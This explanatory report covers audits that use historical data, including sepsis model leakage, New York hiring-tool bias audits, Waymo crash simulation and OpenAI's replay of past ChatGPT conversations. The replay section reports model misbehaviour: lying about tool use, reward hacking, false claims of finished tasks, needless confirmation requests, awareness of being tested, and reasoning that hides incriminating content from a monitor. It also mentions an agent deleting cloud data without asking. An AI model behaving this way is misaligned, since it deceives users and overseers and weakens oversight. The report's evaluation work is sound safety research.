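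Leakage happens when a test includes information that the model would not have had, or that would have been no use to anyone, at the time of a real prediction. The blood result filed four hours early is one example. The first Epic model had a subtler form of leakage because it used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. If the score rises after the order and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the test counts a successful prediction even though the doctor already suspected an infection.

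In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured this effect using recorded model scores from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They varied the cut-off time after which they ignored the scores. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

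| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the last line, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis stays, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so most of the model's apparent skill came from scores that gave clinicians little new information.

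An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data, which could lower its score even without leakage. The median sepsis chart held 22 orders when treatment began and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So sparse early data probably explains a good part of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47, and the Epic model's reliance on clinicians' orders explains some of the rest.

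This correction can also go too far, because a doctor may order a lactate test to rule sepsis out, and an alert an hour later could still change her mind. Kamran and colleagues tested each order separately and found an AUROC of 0.53 with the cut-off at the blood culture and 0.61 with the cut-off at fluids. Since no single order marks when a doctor begins to suspect sepsis, an auditor should report results for several cut-offs.

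The formal onset time can also be later than the point at which clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patients met Sepsis-3, a definition of sepsis that many researchers use. An alert two hours before the formal onset would therefore come five hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started antibiotics. They may have been quicker to treat on paper than they would be on a busy ward, but even half that gap would be at least as long as many of the warning times that researchers report.

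### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) in four health systems. Version 2 sent the alerts while version 1 ran silently. The researchers would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

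| | Michigan | Oregon (OHSU) | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Predictive value per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC, next 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity, next 4 hours | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| Alerts to check per case, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
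| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The per-stay results are much better than those of 2021, and this time they broadly match the vendor's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. Version 2 also performed better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a predictive value of 7% to 14%.

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the analysed encounters at MetroHealth and 6.4% of those in Oregon, so even a low false-alarm rate at MetroHealth produced more false alarms than there were sepsis cases.

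Wong and colleagues set each hospital's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of cases, using the same patients on whom they reported results. But a hospital has to choose its threshold in advance. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases than Emory did.

The results were much weaker when the researchers treated each score as a forecast of whether the patient would develop sepsis within four hours. The predictive value fell to between 2% and 4%, and staff at Michigan would have had to check 69 alerts to find one case.

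Wong and colleagues also moved the cut-off to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so version 2 seems to rely much less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, with more mixed results. With Sepsis-3 as the reference answer, a cut-off at the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not change the AUROC, but a cut-off at the first lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. They concluded that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

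No cut-off can correct a wrong reference answer. Under the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, the test counts her as healthy and treats an alert about her as a false alarm, even though she is the kind of patient an early warning should find.

The bottom row of the table covers the patients Wong and colleagues excluded. Epic advises hospitals not to use version 2's scores in the first hour of a visit unless a complete blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count available. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining patients.

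Of every 1,000 sepsis patients at Michigan, the exclusion removed 301. The model flagged 60% of the other 699, or about 419, so it gave a usable warning for about 42% of the full group. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory. Excluding these patients is defensible when measuring how well the model predicts once it has data, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will get a warning needs the lower figure.

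### Counting patients or counting alerts

An audit's result can depend on the unit of analysis, which is what the auditor counts. Suppose a patient's alerts go off 5, 20 and 50 hours after admission, and she develops sepsis at hour 54. If the auditor counts patients, the model has one success and no failures. If the auditor counts alerts, and calls an alert correct when sepsis follows within eight hours, the model has one success and two failures.

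In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three Boston-area hospitals where an untuned copy of version 2 was running silently. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted patients, with about six false alerts for every true one, and 0.62 when they counted predictions, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

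The per-patient method overstated the model's performance in several ways. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so they didn't count earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The choice of which scores to count also depended on when sepsis began, which clinicians don't know in advance.

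Length of stay can also lower a model's measured performance. In Kamran and colleagues' data, which covered only people admitted to hospital, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while half of those with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours. Taking each patient's highest score therefore gave those without sepsis far more time to reach a high one, which may explain part of version 1's poor results.

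The figure of 0.62 is unusually low even for a per-prediction result. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with the same eight-hour window. Their hospitals had trained the model on local patients, which probably helped. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results. Most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of admission, and scores were more often high early in the stay. Averaging by hour removes the boost to the AUROC that a model gets in a pooled analysis from scoring new arrivals higher than patients on their third day.

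Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because an early false alarm can silence the alert that would have come just before sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduced alerts in their own simulation. Both findings could hold in the same hospital, since muting spares nurses some alerts but also causes missed warnings. If a hospital uses the mute, an auditor should test the model with it switched on.

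The better unit depends on how the hospital uses the score. The per-patient figures are more useful if a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of her stay. If every high score sends an alert to a phone, the per-prediction figures are closer to what the nurses experience.

The choice of patients and of reference answer can change the result just as much. Two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and nearly all of those patients were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues also scored the same model on the same patients under three official definitions of sepsis. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

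Few medical models have had this much outside testing. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications and found that tests on new patients or at outside hospitals were uncommon, and that good results on past cases often came without evidence that care had improved. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the Epic model improved outcomes. It compared death rates before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. The study relied on billing codes, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care hasn't improved.

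### Hiring tools in New York

New York City requires audits on past cases that need no reference answer. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial products and the publication of those audits.

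The auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, she must not work for the vendor or any employer that wants to use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either. She must use historical data, which the city defines as data collected while employers were using the tool on real candidates. Her audit is an example of the first of the three procedures, because she counts decisions the tool has already made and doesn't have to rerun it.

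If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which means any other data, including invented applicants. The published summary must then explain why historical data was not used and where the test data came from. An employer with three years of sufficient records can't choose test data instead, so a vendor can't swap real applicants for invented ones that make its tool look better. But the rules don't state how many applicants are enough. In the city's own example, the vendor also collects the records from several employers and gives them to the auditor, who would need some way to check that none are missing.

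The main result is the impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

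The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, where groups can be very small. In the example, the tool selects seven of the 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

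Some tools give each applicant a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can hide large differences at the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each score above the median, and the ten highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top ten, it will interview no women.

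The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. A tool that selected applicants at random would, on average, have ratios close to 1. The mandatory audit covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could also have ratios close to 1.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, and *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, agree on the review's main findings. Both accounts come from firms with services to sell to worried employers, and Timko and Schmidt's consultancy offers help with bias audits.

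The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32 companies, which nobody has fully investigated. They concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly posted.

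The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review published audits more closely. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody has complained about. All 32 companies in the review had published an audit, so the review did not include any employer that uses a hiring tool and publishes nothing. A rejected applicant may never learn that a tool was used, and so would not know to complain.

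## How are past conversations replayed through a language model?

An auditor can replay past conversations with a chatbot, grade the new replies and estimate how often the model misbehaves, even though these conversations rarely have a reference answer like the sepsis patients' diagnoses.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this kind of replay. It describes Deployment Simulation, a method in which OpenAI replays recent ChatGPT conversations through a model it has not yet released. The method is not independent, because the researchers work for OpenAI and an OpenAI model grades the replies. It is also not an audit of a deployed model, because the test takes place before release. But the researchers also compared their forecasts with what the models did after release, which helps outside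 auditors judge how far they can trust replay.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI plans to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and first wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. A user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a weekend in Lisbon, received a plan, and then asked whether a museum in the plan is open on Mondays.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and remove everything after it, which leaves a conversation prefix. If they pick the museum question, the prefix contains GPT-5.2's plan but not its answer about Mondays.
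2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the real ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers add any important new kind to their list, write a grader's instructions for each kind, and freeze those instructions.
5. The grader labels the replies. If it flags 20 in every 100,000 for inventing a fact, the forecast for GPT-5.4 in real use is 20 per 100,000.
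6. After release, the same grader labels a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The grader's instructions are frozen because a stricter definition of an invented fact would raise the measured rate even if GPT-5.4 behaved exactly as forecast. But if the grader misses about half of all invented facts in both the replay and real use, the two rates will still agree and both will be too low. The comparison tests only the replay, so the researchers have to validate the grader separately.

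Each replay covers a single reply. In preliminary experiments, the researchers simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The sample came from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It left out ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, coding sessions, other companies' software built on OpenAI's models, and every conversation with an attached file. The reported rates therefore describe ordinary text chat, and a hospital with its own chatbot built on GPT-5.4 couldn't assume that they applied to its patients.

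The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure for GPT-5.4. Eleven are forbidden content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Eight are misleading or unhelpful behaviour, such as inventing a tool's result, falsely claiming to have finished a task, or asking for needless confirmation. The last covers replies in which the model's reasoning mentions that it is in a test.

### Forecasts and outcomes

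The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, because both models were already in use. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Their main results use the April forecasts, which were made without knowledge of the outcomes but came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release the model.

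The simplest thing to forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. The researchers compared replay with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, which OpenAI built around cases its models were handling badly. These prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content, so there were 27 changes to predict across three releases.

| Real change in the rate | Replay predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted the direction |
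|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Replay did much better on the large changes, but both methods were close to guessing on the small ones. Before a release, nobody knows which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so a developer can't tell whether a forecast is for a large change or a small one.

Three of the six large changes that the difficult prompts missed concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the results predicted neither an increase nor a decrease, and the researchers counted each one as a miss. Excluding extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven of ten, which is a small difference in a small sample. But the extremism cases reveal a weakness of fixed test sets. Once every model passes, the set can't show whether a failure is becoming more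 common.

Replay also predicts how often a model will show a behavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence for replay, because some failures are always far more common than others, and any method that reflects this will get a high correlation. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the replay forecasts correlate with the observed rates at about 0.88, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates used as forecasts without any replay.

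So assuming that nothing will change is a hard baseline to beat, and replay did not do so overall. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
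| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also forecast that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts less than half as often as GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 actually fabricated them more often.

Williams and colleagues compared the methods by scoring each forecast on how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast rate p and K failures in N replies, the score is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N, and lower is better. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It scored better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

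Common failures influence that average most. Replay's gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Because the result depends on so few categories, the test can't show whether replay is generally better or worse than assuming no change.

The evidence that replay gives better rates than the difficult prompts also depends on which version of the forecasts is used. With the forecasts from before the release, an advantage as large as replay's would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the two methods were equally good. With the April forecasts, that figure fell to 0.6%. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error in their calculation of the forecasts from the difficult prompts. Correcting it raised the figure to 4.7%, and they caution against treating this final result as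 confirmation.

They also found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made replay look better compared with assuming no change. They published the results at all three stages. An auditor should do the same, because a reader who saw only the April figures would trust the method far too much.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking and classifies as reward hacking. The model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. For example, if a user asks for 17% of 2,340, the model might send the calculation to the browser and present this as a search.

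Replay would have caught calculator hacking before release. The researchers later gave GPT-5.1 prefixes from conversations with GPT-5, and their automated audit found the behaviour in the new replies. This is encouraging because GPT-5's conversations didn't have to contain the failure for GPT-5.1 to show it. But calculator hacking was common, and it was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in this ChatGPT traffic. Finding it in hindsight is weak evidence that the audit would detect a rare failure, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than about once in 200,000 messages.

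Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a large drop, when the rate actually more than tripled.

### Errors from the replay and errors from changed usage

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4.

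Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-5.4 makes a certain false claim in 40 of every 100,000 replies in real use. When the researchers replay its own conversations, the rate is 10 per 100,000. The model and the conversations are the same in both cases, so apart from random variation, the difference must come from the environment. When they replay GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.4, the rate is 12 per 100,000. Both replays use the same model and environment, so the difference between 10 and 12 comes from the conversations, again apart from random variation.

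The forecast is 12 and the real rate is 40. The total error, 12/40, is the environment error (10/40) multiplied by the usage error (12/10). The two errors partly cancel, because the environment makes the forecast too low and the older conversations raise it a little. An auditor who looked only at the total error might not notice how unrealistic her replay was.

For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. If the environment had matched the live product perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay used different software from the live product to generate replies, and they say they have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation.

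Changes in how people used the models mattered less than the researchers expected, but all these models served similar users through a similar product. Williams and colleagues warn that replay might not work as well after the launch of a model with major new abilities, since old conversations might contain few requests that use them.

Usage can also change while the model stays the same. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

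### Replaying a deployer's logs

Replay is useful when an auditor wants to know what would happen if the deployer changed something. To measure how the current model behaves, an auditor with access to the deployer's logs can instead grade the replies already in them.

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's chatbot offers a new version. The auditor could take a random sample of last month's patient messages, which she should draw herself, and replay them through the current version first. If the failure rate differs much from the rate in the recorded replies, her replay environment is wrong, and she should fix it before testing the new version. She would then make no further changes to her grader, run the new version on the same messages, and record a forecast of its failure rate beside the current rate. A month after the update, she could check whether the forecast or the old rate was closer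 to the new version's actual failure rate.

OpenAI has since used a similar paired comparison for its coding agent, Codex. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 tasks from OpenAI staff through both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Both models worked on the same tasks, so a difference in workload can't explain the gap.

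The monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, which might explain part of the gap between them. It judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra's reasoning also showed more signs that it suspected a test, though the gap was about as large among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such signs. An outside auditor could have people examine a sample of both models' actions without seeing the reasoning, and check whether Astra still misbehaved less.

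### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers who can't get a company's logs can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and users agreed to let them publish the conversations without names. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll removed the last reply from about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer models write a replacement, and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

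For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 24 or 4 per 100,000. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

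Sheahan and Carroll call the predictions "surprisingly accurate", which is fair for data this old, but individual forecasts can be much further off than the average. In their wider test of five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor who finds a failure in one of every 10,000 replies therefore can't rule out that the real rate is one in 1,000.

An outsider would probably get larger errors than these. The OpenAI researchers ran WildChat through the same safety and sampling system they used to measure real traffic. An outsider who uses the model through its API may get different filters, tools and standing instructions. Developers can also train their models on WildChat, because it is public.

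Outsiders usually can't see a model's raw reasoning either. The grader can recognise forbidden content without it, but uses it to judge whether a model misled the user on purpose. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it about tripled, because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

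WildChat works worst for failures in agentic use, where a model uses tools or carries out a task in many steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking, and report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, since six of the eight are agentic. It may come from raw rates, where a category with almost no failures in one dataset can produce an enormous ratio. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which is still used mostly for conversation, so a public dataset of short chats from 2023 would presumably be an even poorer guide to a coding agent.

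As of early December 2026, no one outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication of Deployment Simulation, and no other laboratory appears to have published its own version. Outsiders can generate and grade the replies in the WildChat study, but they need OpenAI's private data to check the results against real use. Transluce, which has agreed to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, would be better placed than most to check the method if its review extends that far. Other developers could test WildChat against their own traffic to see whether a dataset collected from ChatGPT users is also useful for models that OpenAI didn't build.

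### Fifteen models and the agreement with Petri

Public conversations also let an auditor compare models from competing companies on the same cases. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories. They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, but gave it no list of failures because laboratories disagree about what a model should refuse.

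An OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models, as the researchers acknowledge. They repeated the grading with o3 as the judge and got almost the same ranking, with five of the 105 pairs of models reversed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it could share the bias. A judge from another company would have been a better check.

They then compared their ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations to draw out high-stakes misbehaviour, such as deception or attempts to undermine human oversight. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven models they had in common. This agreement is surprising because WildChat conversations are so ordinary. About two-thirds of those in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

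Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri, and don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, easy-to-run tests on everyday chat would reveal something about much rarer dangers. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends largely on common failures, such as agreeing to too much, making things up or handling refusals badly. Both tests would then measure general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence that WildChat can detect a model that would sabotage its overseers.

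Release dates could also account for some of the agreement. Both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time, and if newer models score better on two tests, the tests will produce similar rankings even if they measure different things. The researchers also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates, so a few matches may be wrong. Comparing WildChat with Petri's results for specific behaviours among models released at about the same time would help separate these explanations.

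## What if the world would have reacted differently?

When an auditor replays a chat, she usually stops after one new reply, so she doesn't need to know how the user would have answered it. But a self-driving car makes many decisions every second, and other drivers respond to them. A record shows how people and machines responded to the original decisions, so once the tested model acts differently, the rest of the record may no longer show what would have happened.

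### A car that brakes earlier

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with another car 24 metres behind it at the same speed. A pedestrian is standing near the kerb. In the record, the self-driving car kept its speed, the pedestrian stayed where she was, and nothing happened. An auditor replays the drive with new software, which brakes for the pedestrian at 3 metres per second squared.

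After t seconds of braking, the self-driving car is 1.5t² metres behind its recorded position. The recorded car behind it doesn't slow down, because its driver had no reason to that day. In the replay, that car closes the 24-metre gap in four seconds, hits the self-driving car at a relative speed of 12 metres per second, and then passes through it.

In fixed replay, everything except the tested system behaves as recorded. In reactive simulation, the other road users respond to what the tested system does. If the driver behind starts braking 1.5 seconds after the self-driving car, and brakes just as hard, he stops 1.5 metres short of it. If he starts after two seconds, he hits it at 6 metres per second.

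Fixed replay can also hide a collision. Suppose a car running the old software pulled out of a side road, and a lorry driver braked to let it in. If the new software waits a second longer, the lorry in the replay still brakes, and the car pulls into a gap that a real driver might not have left.

Fixed replay assumes that everyone else would have done the same thing whatever the tested system did. This is reasonable when they couldn't see the difference or had no time to respond to it. Reactive simulation assumes that the auditor's model of other people is accurate. In the braking example, half a second of response time determines whether there is a crash, so the auditor should run the case with a range of response times and report how many runs end in a crash.

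### Waymo's simulations

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combined the two methods. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. A trained operator sat in each car and could take over from the software. After a takeover, nobody could see what the software would have done, so Waymo simulated it.

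1. Waymo started the simulation from the car's position and speed just before the takeover, and ran the software on the recorded sensor data.
2. It compared the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. If they never overlapped, it counted no collision.
3. If they did overlap, it replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve. Waymo had fitted its models to data from real collisions and near-collisions.
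4. If the two still touched, Waymo estimated how badly people would have been hurt.

Waymo used the software version that had been driving at the time. Its engineers had since used these takeovers to improve the software, so good results from a newer version would have been misleading.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. When it included another 65,000 miles driven with no operator in the car, Waymo counted 47 contacts (18 actual and 29 simulated) and expected none to cause severe injuries. Most of the count depends on the simulation, including five of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag.

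Waymo modeled only one response by other people to each situation, although Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers' response times vary. Waymo also used these models only after finding an overlap, so the models could remove false collisions like the one in the braking example but couldn't reveal a collision that the fixed replay had hidden. Each simulation covered only a few seconds, which limited both kinds of error.

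Waymo sometimes kept the other driver's recorded path on purpose. Late one night, a driver came towards one of its cars in the wrong direction. Waymo assumed that this driver was too impaired or tired to respond. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. If Waymo had modeled an alert driver, the other car might have swerved, and the collision would not have been counted.

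Waymo also ran its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers. Some of these crashes may have been unavoidable for any driver, so a raw count of collisions would be hard to interpret without a standard of comparison. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard Waymo uses, a simulated human driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired" and "eyes on the conflict". When NIEON replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake, it reduced the serious injury risk in the reconstructed crashes by 84%.

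No real driver performs like NIEON all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The simulation also runs braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best result for NIEON, whereas a person has to choose one. But Waymo sets NIEON's response time, and a slower NIEON would be easier to beat. The company uses a stricter setting for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. Before starting driverless service in a new area, Waymo requires its software to do at least as well as NIEON in each group of test scenarios, on both collisions and serious injuries.

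To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track, using soft mannequins as pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator has to predict at least as many collisions as happen on the track.

Waymo's collision count leaves out crashes in which another vehicle hits only the rear of its car. It would therefore exclude the crash in the braking example, though that crash could still count as a serious injury. Kusano and colleagues argue that this makes no difference because NIEON would be hit in the same cases. That isn't obvious, since a car that brakes earlier than NIEON gives the driver behind less warning. The tests also ignore later collisions with road users who weren't part of the original conflict, because Waymo would have to estimate how those people would behave. A swerve that avoids a pedestrian but puts the car in front of a bus could therefore pass.

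Waymo's staff did all this work with the company's own software and models, but outsiders can run similar tests on any driving software they can obtain. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, started from 143 real crashes between passenger cars in China and built a test around rear-end crashes, the most common type. Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, controlled the rear car. Zhou observed Apollo's behavior but did not use its internal workings.

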